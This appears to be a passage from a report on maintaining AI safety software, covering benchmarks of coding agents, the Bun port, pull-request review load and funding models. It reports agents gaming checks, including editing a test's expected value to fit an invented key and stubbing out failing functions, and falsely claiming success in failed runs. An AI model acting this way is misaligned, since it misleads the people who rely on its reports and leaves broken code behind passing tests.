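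The expected values used to test an agent's repairs must be kept in a file the agent can't edit, so that it can't change them to make a test pass. Matter copied the open-source project nonebot2 and added a security check that needed a secret key missing from the repository. The agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected value in the test to match.

A correct repair can fail the comparison if the old number was wrong, as with GPQA scores from older versions of lm-evaluation-harness. Someone has to decide which number is right and, if it is the new one, replace the reference value and explain why.

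### What the benchmarks measure

Agents' scores depend heavily on how much of the environment they have to build. In CORE-Bench, which Nadgir and colleagues studied, an agent receives a paper's code, data and README and is expected to run the code to get the requested results. Version 1.1 has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science, and the best agent now solves all of them.

Older CORE-Bench scores are out of date. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 26.7% for GPT-5 on the earlier hard version. The same model scores 84.6% on version 1.1 with a different scaffold, OpenAI's Codex CLI. The tasks also changed, because Nadgir and colleagues had found 15 errors in the earlier version and 20 tasks that agents could solve with a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file already in the repository.

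DeployBench is harder. An agent starts with a bare virtual machine that has no graphics drivers, and a hidden test runs a short version of an experiment from the paper. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 AI research repositories created since 2024, with the drivers already installed. The benchmark in *SetupX* (2026) consists of 100 general Python projects, and Matter gives the system's score on it.

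| Benchmark and date | Task | Sample | Best score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1, June 2026 | Rerun a paper's code and report its results | 39 tasks | 100% | Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent |
| CORE-Bench OOD, June 2026 | The same, mostly in engineering, physics and economics | 19 tasks | 100% | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with Codex CLI |
| SetupX, May 2026 | Set up a Python project | 100 projects | 92% | SetupX (Claude Code scored 73%) |
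| DeployBench, June 2026 | Set up a paper's experiment on a bare machine | 51 tasks | 51% | GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenHands |
| DeployBench, older code only | The same, for code released from 2011 to 2018 | 10 tasks | 40% | GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenHands |
| ResearchEnvBench, March 2026 | Run AI research code on several graphics processors | The repositories among the 44 that support it | 37.5% | Best of four agents |

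Agents scored low even on code that is known to work. CORE-Bench takes its tasks from CodeOcean, a site for runnable research code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this favours projects that already reproduce. Wang, Qian and colleagues likewise left out any paper whose code they couldn't run. Ordinary abandoned repositories may be in worse condition, as Muttakin and colleagues' failed attempts to run published packages suggest.

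None of these benchmarks directly tests migration between library versions. The older code in DeployBench comes closest, but only five of the ten artifacts needed compatibility repairs, too few for a useful success rate. To repair one of them, a 2011 storage system called SILT, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that translated an old programming interface into its modern equivalent, and changed eight other files. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-Mini, replaced some outdated names, stopped, and reported that the job was only partly done.

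Agents' reports of success are often wrong. In 60 failed DeployBench runs, the agent chose to stop and reported success. Twelve of these were runs of GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved 26 tasks. If it reported success on all 26, nearly a third of its success reports (12 of 38) were false. Asking agents how confident they are doesn't help. Nadgir and colleagues tested five agents that were right 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

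Agents still save people a lot of time. In the same study, five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Working without one took 2.11 times as long, and five of the 25 unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did essentially all the work. The participants had co-written the study. They also had no independent way to check that the reproduced results were correct, so the experiment measures only speed.

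### Claude and the TransformerLens adapters

Writing adapters for TransformerLens is a promising job for an agent because Hugging Face's code already provides a correct implementation to work from. When Larson announced version 3.0 in April 2026, he said he had begun developing a tool that would take the name of a Hugging Face architecture and have Claude generate the foundation of an adapter. A contributor would then finish the adapter and run the verification suite. Larson described the tool as a first step towards possibly automating adapters altogether.

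It is unclear what became of the tool. The migration guide had been updated to cover more than 50 architectures, up from 48, but it doesn't mention the tool. The increase doesn't show whether Claude drafted any of the new adapters.

Comparing a model's final outputs may not be enough to check such adapters. Because the bridge runs Hugging Face's own code, the model can produce the right logits even if the adapter attaches a hook in the wrong place. A researcher who asks for the output of the attention layer might then get values from just before or after it. A reviewer who knows the architecture, or a test of the individual hooks, has to catch that mistake.

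### The port of Bun

The best-documented large job by coding agents is the port of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the port took 11 days in May. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated 535,496 lines of Zig. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it.

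When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours. He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year without Claude. It used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices, more than 16 times the amount Bryce Meyer requested for two months of work on TransformerBridge.

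Bun had unusually good tests. They make more than a million individual checks and are written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version without changes. They all passed on six platforms before Sumner merged the code. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have). In one, a feature worked for developers but broke for users because an essential step was inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of the version that users install.

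The 11 days also exclude later work, including 11 rounds of security review. Bun (2026) released the port in version 1.4 on 20 August, more than three months after the merge. Anthropic's Claude Code was using the port before that release. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected his copy of Claude Code in July and found Bun's unreleased version number in it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest. He also used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a newer model than any in the benchmark table.

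Rewriting a research library with few tests this way would be much riskier. Bun's tests specify the program's behaviour in great detail, and its creator, Sumner, knew the old code well enough to compare it with the new. The developers of TransformerLens have set aside the acceptance tests for `HookedTransformer`, and few new maintainers know their library as well as Sumner knew Bun. Agents could write the missing tests, but tests based on the current behaviour would also preserve its bugs. A researcher may also publish a wrong activation without noticing the error, whereas a Bun user is likely to notice a crash.

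### More contributions than maintainers can review

Agents also make it easier for other people to send code, which someone still has to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

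| Code review at the company | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues attribute only part of the rise in output to AI, and their main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. The company was also an especially favourable setting, with no limits on the use of AI tools. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but developers reverse faulty changes only if they notice the faults.

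A library with a single maintainer can't recruit more reviewers the way a company can. If an unpaid maintainer spends 1.2 of 4.8 weekly maintenance hours on reviews, and pull requests grow as much as they did at this company, reviews alone will take 3.7 hours a week. Open-source projects may also be getting contributions from people who know the code less well. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the pull requests that people wrote with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code. Most of these pull requests closed without an explicit review, and those from people with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

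Some projects have restricted AI-written contributions. The Zig project, whose language Bun left, forbids them, according to besthub.dev's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days*, an aggregator's summary. HELM requires contributors to open an issue first, which limits unwanted code from both people and AI agents. But *On Autopilot?* found that guidelines for AI agents were still scarce. A ban is hard to enforce because maintainers often can't tell whether AI wrote a patch, and it also turns away good fixes. Requiring a reference-output test with every change that affects results would probably work better for a research library. Contributors would then do more of the checking, and maintainers could start with the test instead of several hundred lines of code.

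### What agents leave to maintainers

Agents can already do much of the work of installing old code, tracing errors and replacing renamed functions, if someone checks the results. They can also draft adapters and tests. These jobs take up much of a maintainer's time, so a single maintainer with a good agent and good reference tests could probably look after a larger library than before.

Maintainers still have to make design decisions that tests can't settle. Whether to remove `HookedTransformer`, for example, depends on what TransformerLens users need. Maintainers may also find it harder to know which contributors to trust, because an attacker could use agents to build up a record of useful changes like Jia Tan's in xz with much less effort.

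A person also has to control releases and answer for what they contain. If an agent could publish releases itself, one false report that a repair had worked could send faulty code to every user who installs the next version. If a release turns out to change published scores, a person has to warn the affected researchers and decide whether to withdraw it. An agent could probably adapt Lucent to today's Colab quickly, but someone with publishing rights would still have to release the repaired version.

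## Choosing what to maintain and paying for it

Coding agents make repairs faster, but few AI safety tools have a person paid to check and release the fixes, so funders have to choose which tools to support.

Public funders usually start by checking whether software is already in use. The UK's Research Software Maintenance Fund accepts only existing software that currently supports UK research, according to UKRI, the public body that pays for the fund. A Canadian fund of the same name requires active use outside the team that wrote the software, according to Lakehead University's *Call for Proposals*. These rules exclude most code written for a single paper but still admit far more tools than anyone can pay to maintain.

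### Five criteria for a safety tool

| Criterion | How to measure it | How an applicant could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Current dependents | Count public projects that import the tool and have changed in the past six months | Include course exercises, copies and automated downloads |
| Cost of replacement | Time an outsider who rebuilds one function with its tests, then scale up | Quote the size of the whole code base, including parts nobody uses |
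| Lack of a substitute | Repeat three recent analyses with the closest rival | Describe the tool so narrowly that no rival qualifies |
| Continued use of the method | Count new papers that run the method | Count citations, including those from critics |
| Safety decisions that rest on the results | Ask the organisations concerned to name the decisions | List famous organisations that tried the tool once |

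The number of dependents is the easiest criterion to measure, but a funder who ranks tools only by dependents may pay for software that would have survived anyway. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that scientific projects with more downstream users stayed active longer, though this doesn't prove that the users kept them alive.

When a tool is replaced, agents mainly reduce the work of rewriting the code. Downstream users still have to move their own work to the new tool and check that their results haven't changed. Paper counts are slow to show that a method is losing favour, because this year's papers reflect methods chosen a year or more ago.

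Use in safety decisions should probably carry the most weight, because an error can harm people who have never used the software. A wrong score in a government's test of hacking skills matters more than a wrong activation in a student's exercise, even if the student's library has a hundred times as many dependents. This criterion is the hardest to check, since companies and governments rarely publish how they reached a decision. A funder could ask an organisation what it would do if the tool stopped working next month. An organisation that would repair the tool itself might also be willing to pay for its upkeep.

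Reviewers, like applicants, can cheat. In the British fund's second round, applicants reviewed one another's first-stage bids. According to *Research Software Maintenance Fund* (Chue Hong, Aragon and Roubickova, 2026), the organisers divided each research area into "pots" and gave applicants bids from a different pot to review, which made it harder to mark down direct rivals. Staff also compared the reviewers' scores with their written comments. Such a system would be harder to run in AI safety, where the people best able to judge a tool often use it or helped to write it. When Neel Nanda funded TransformerLens, for example, he was a user of the tool and had helped to write it.

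### Underproduction

A funder can also look for underproduced software, which *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (2024) defines as low quality but highly important. In an ordinary market, high demand raises prices and attracts more producers. Volunteers choose their own tasks, so no similar price signal directs them to the software that most needs work.

Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, developed a way to measure the gap. They collect comparable pieces of software, choose one measure of quality and one of importance, decide what a good match between the two would look like, and calculate how far each piece departs from it. Their baseline is that a package should have the same rank for importance as for quality. The score is

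*U* = ln(importance rank / quality rank)

Rank 1 is the lowest for both measures. A score of zero means the ranks match, and a positive score means the package is underproduced.

They applied this to 21,902 packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. They measured a package's importance by how many computers had it installed, among about 200,000 whose owners shared this information. They measured its quality by estimating how quickly maintainers resolved bugs, allowing for severity and for bugs still open. At least 4,327 packages, about a fifth, were underproduced. Many of the worst cases were desktop programs, including one that manages a computer's power settings.

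The table applies the formula to three hypothetical safety tools, using active dependents for importance and the median time to close a bug for quality.

| Tool | Active dependents | Days to close a bug | Importance rank | Quality rank | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation library | 400 | 90 | 3 | 1 | ln(3/1) = 1.10 |
| Test harness | 150 | 20 | 2 | 3 | ln(2/3) = −0.41 |
| Feature viewer | 30 | 45 | 1 | 2 | ln(1/2) = −0.69 |

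The activation library is the only underproduced tool. If its maintainer installs a bot that closes issues automatically, and its median time to close an issue falls to 14 days, the library's quality rank rises to 3, the harness's drops to 2 and the viewer's drops to 1. Each tool's two ranks then match, so all three scores are zero, even though nobody has fixed a bug.

The scores are also relative, so they would stay the same if all three tools took ten times as long to close bugs. Champion and Hill acknowledge that their method can find the worst tools in a batch but can't show that the whole batch is in trouble, which may well be true of AI safety tools.

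In a large collection, the logarithm also gives great weight to very low quality ranks. A Debian package ranked 100th from the bottom in importance and last in quality scores 4.6, while the most widely installed package scores only 0.7 if its quality is average. Funders should therefore check a tool's importance separately before acting on a high score.

Champion and Hill tested the measure against updates to a package by someone other than its maintainer, which Debian's developers already treat as a warning sign. Their model predicts about 0.05 such updates for a package that scores zero and 0.50 for one that scores five. They admit that the test isn't fully independent, because popular packages with slow repairs are likely to attract outside help anyway.

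### Maintain, freeze or retire

| Decision | What the maintainers promise | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | Repairs, support for new models and answers to users | People still use the method and no substitute covers their work |
| Freeze | A last verified version that people can still install, and perhaps fixes for serious faults | People need the tool mainly to check or repeat older results |
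| Retire | One final release and no repairs after a stated date | A substitute covers most of the current work |

Funders need more than the underproduction score to choose what to maintain. Retiring the activation library may be the best decision, even though it has the highest score, if a rival library can already repeat its recent analyses. The test harness has a negative score, but a funder should keep paying for it if a government relies on its results and has no alternative.

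Maintainers often drift into a fourth option, in which they stop work without announcing it and leave the project looking open, as Microsoft did with Counterfit. Users then keep building on it and reporting bugs.

Maintainers who plan to retire a tool should first post a dated notice on its repository and package page, at least several months before support ends. The notice should name whoever holds the publishing rights and invite offers to take over. Maintainers should also contact the largest downstream users directly, since people who installed the tool a year ago may never look at its page again.

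The final release has to work when a user runs the ordinary installation command. Lucent's last improvements were never available that way. Before the final release, maintainers should fix known security flaws, limit dependencies to versions they have tested, and add a message that tells users when support ends. They can also deposit a container for anyone who needs the exact environment later.

Besides links to alternative tools, users need a list of the functions each one lacks and a worked example of moving an analysis from the old tool to the new one. HELM's policy has a dated notice and a list of alternatives, though its maintainers chose to freeze the software rather than retire it.

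Retiring software also takes paid work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source maintenance, paid for some of this work at the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects. Domenech Burin (2026) reports in *Building a Method* that the contract included an inventory of infrastructure to help the foundation move inactive projects to "Emeritus" status.

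### A yearly budget for one library

The budget below is for an invented Python library with several hundred active dependents and no public web service. Every price and quantity is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Full-time maintainer | Two days a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $120,000, plus 25% for insurance, payroll taxes and similar costs | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Test hardware | One graphics processor for two hours a night and eight for three hours a week, at $2 per processor-hour | $4,000 | $4,000 |
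| Hosting | Documentation, containers and test data, at $100 a month | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Overlap | Three months' pay for a successor, once every two years | $18,750 | $7,500 |
| Administration | 10% of the other items | $17,395 | $7,270 |
| **Total** | | **$191,345** | **$79,970** |

People account for 97% of the full-time budget before administration. Dropping the test hardware would save about 2% but remove the checks most likely to catch a silent change in results. The two-year interval between maintainers is based on TransformerLens, which Bryce Meyer maintained for 22 months before Jonah Larson took over. The administration rate affects the total more than either hardware or hosting does. At a university that charged 50%, the full-time total would rise to about $261,000.

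The $60,000 a year implied by Meyer's Manifund appeal would pay for two days a week in this budget, with nothing left for hardware, hosting or overlap. Arcadia Impact estimated about £120,000 a year per full-time worker for Inspect Evals. That is $156,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, close to this budget's salary line. Johnny Lin's $250,000 for Neuronpedia also had to cover servers. On Manifund he called that amount close to the minimum and said $500,000 would be ideal. He has since closed the appeal because it no longer reflects the project's situation.

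Individual appeals for funding tend to be based on what one committed person will accept, but a budget for lasting upkeep has to cover the cost of replacing that person. If Meyer's successor had needed a normal salary, a funder who had budgeted at Meyer's rate would have had less than half the money required.

The budget can also help a funder decide whether a substitute is good enough to justify retiring a library. Suppose 200 active users would each need 20 hours to switch, and an hour of their time costs $75. Switching would cost them $300,000, or about 19 months of full-time upkeep, so retirement saves money overall only if the library would otherwise need support for longer than that. Because users bear the switching cost, a funder that considers only its own spending will tend to retire tools too early.

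### What maintenance funding has achieved

The Sovereign Tech Fund, the Sovereign Tech Agency's main programme, has the most rigorous evaluation. It has paid €39 million to more than 110 projects, an average of about €350,000 each, through contracts that start at €50,000 and last six to 24 months. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) studied 12 repositories from four early recipients: the data-transfer tool curl, the Python and Ruby package systems, and tools for the Fortran language. It estimated what would have happened without the money, using a statistical model based on up to 62 similar repositories that the fund had not supported.

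| Quarterly activity | Estimated effect of funding | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged changes | +175% | 0.04 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

Domenech Burin concludes that the money increased work by existing developers without attracting new ones. The results for closed issues and releases are too uncertain to count as evidence of no effect, and the estimate for releases points to a substantial fall. The increase in commits is also partly the work the contracts paid for. The author works for the agency, the margins of error are wide, and none of the four projects resembles a small safety library. Even so, a funder who pays a single maintainer can expect more work from that person but can't count on a second maintainer appearing unless the budget includes one.

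Small donations seem to do less. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), a study of GitHub's sponsorship scheme, found that developers made more commits shortly after gaining a sponsor, but found no lasting growth in their activity.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, started paying for the upkeep of biomedical software in 2019. Its own review, *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, reports 193 grants totalling $51.8 million, an average of about $268,000. In a cycle announced in August 2021, 35 projects shared $11.1 million (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2021). Maintainers of mature projects generally felt able to handle the technical work and wanted help with project management, recruiting contributors and long-term survival.

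Nearly half of the funded projects reported working with other open-source projects. In Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *How Open Source Software Is Transforming Biomedicine* (2024), the developer Robert Haase credits the programme with turning his software into a community project that no longer relies on one person. These results are more encouraging than the German one, but most of the evidence comes from grantees' own reports, with no comparison group. The initiative also picked projects that were already popular. Its summary shows yearly mentions of ImageJ/Fiji, an image analysis program, rising from under 10,000 in 2013 to nearly 100,000 in 2022, but the programme began only in 2019.

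The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports projects through its *Cyberinfrastructure Systems for Scientific Innovation (CSSI)* programme for at most ten years, apart from a possible one-off award to help a team carry out a plan for other income. The programme's web page now lists it as waiting for a new call for proposals.

A newer NSF programme, *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*, offers $40 million for 40 to 60 awards of up to $300,000 for planning and up to $1.5 million for larger projects. It funds security improvements and organisations to manage open-source software. Its predecessor, POSE, was for new managing organisations and excluded tool development. Many small safety projects would struggle to qualify for PESOSE because university applicants need a full-time research or teaching post, a tenure-track position or a leading role in an open-source office,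 and other applicants must be employees of an eligible American organisation. NSF's measures of success include start-ups, data sets and people hired into technical jobs, none of which measures whether the software still works.

The Software Sustainability Institute runs the UK's Research Software Maintenance Fund with a £5.8 million investment from UKRI. The first round awarded just under £3 million to 13 projects, according to the institute's *RSMF Round 1 Projects*. My Research Connect's *Research Software Maintenance Fund* lists a maximum grant of £500,000 and says the larger grants last two years. In the second round, the institute funded 19 of 229 first-stage applications, or 8%. Aragon and Chue Hong (2026), in *Research Software Maintenance Fund awards funding to 19 projects in Round 2*, put the total at about £2.6 million, with each project receiving up to £150,000 over no more than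 12 months. The maximum is about $195,000 at the exchange rate assumed above, just enough for the full-time budget. The first-round projects began in January 2026 and can run until February 2028, so it is too early to know what the money achieved.

AI safety funders have mostly made smaller or shorter awards, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's six-month grants of $40,000 to $50,000. The $250,000 for an engineer on HELM is among the larger known awards. No AI safety funder seems to have published an evaluation of its software grants like the German one, though Manifund's Austin Chen wrote that his $2,500 grant to Neuronpedia was one of his most prescient. The project's growth supports that view, but later, larger grants also contributed to the growth.

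Evaluating safety tools would require different measures from those in the German study. Domenech Burin's *Building a Method* warns that fewer commits may mean that a project needs less maintenance, and that more reported security flaws may mean that developers are looking harder. The agency therefore chooses measures to fit the goal of each contract. For curl, where the goal was to clear a backlog, it looked at closed issues and how long they took to resolve. If the goal for a safety library were correct results on current models, a suitable measure would be the share of reference tests that pass with the latest PyTorch.

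### Upkeep or new tools?

New software seldom supports itself within the length of one grant. One respondent in *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (2020), a collection of responses about the NSF programme, argued that a reasonably large project can't be expected to sustain itself after only three to five years of funding. If the money stops at that point, the funder loses much of what it paid for, and the next group may have to write the same code again. New tools also find other support more easily than existing ones, since their developers can publish papers about them.

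The strongest objection is that upkeep has no natural end. Another respondent said that developers and maintainers need to be paid but that NSF "can't pay for them all". Five libraries at $191,345 each would cost almost $1 million a year, and a funder with a fixed budget would have to reject that much new work every year, possibly including tools better than the ones it kept.

Paying for maintenance can also keep a poor standard in use. Malviya Thakur and colleagues warn that without a wider view of the field, funders may pay for duplicate projects or sustain poor-quality software. People choose a tool partly because others use it, so if funders count dependents when allocating money, popular tools get more of it. In evaluation, people may keep using a flawed test because it is the only one with years of earlier scores to compare against. A funded maintainer would have reason to keep that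 test running, and a researcher with a better one would have to persuade everybody to give up those comparisons.

The history of TransformerLens supports both sides. Nanda wrote it because the existing tools frustrated him, so a funder who had backed only those tools would have missed it. But Meyer's 2025 grant was for fixing the library's main design flaw, which suggests that maintenance money can pay for replacing a poor design as well as preserving it. Whether it does depends on what the funder asks for. A grant that paid only for bug and compatibility fixes would probably have kept the old design in place longer.

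One compromise, suggested in the 2020 responses, is for groups to compete to have a permanent organisation take on their software instead of competing for maintenance grants. In AI safety, a team of three or four engineers could maintain several libraries and cover for one another, much as Arcadia's staff do with a collection of tests. This would reduce the cost of overlap, but it would give one organisation a lot of influence over which tools become standard.

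A funder can limit that risk without creating a new institution. The UK fund encourages bids that merge similar software or connect different programs, which makes it easier for users to leave a poor tool. Upkeep grants could also run for two years at a time, and before each renewal the funder could pay an outsider for a week to repeat three recent analyses with the strongest competing tool. At $75 an hour, that would cost $3,000, less than 1% of two years' upkeep.
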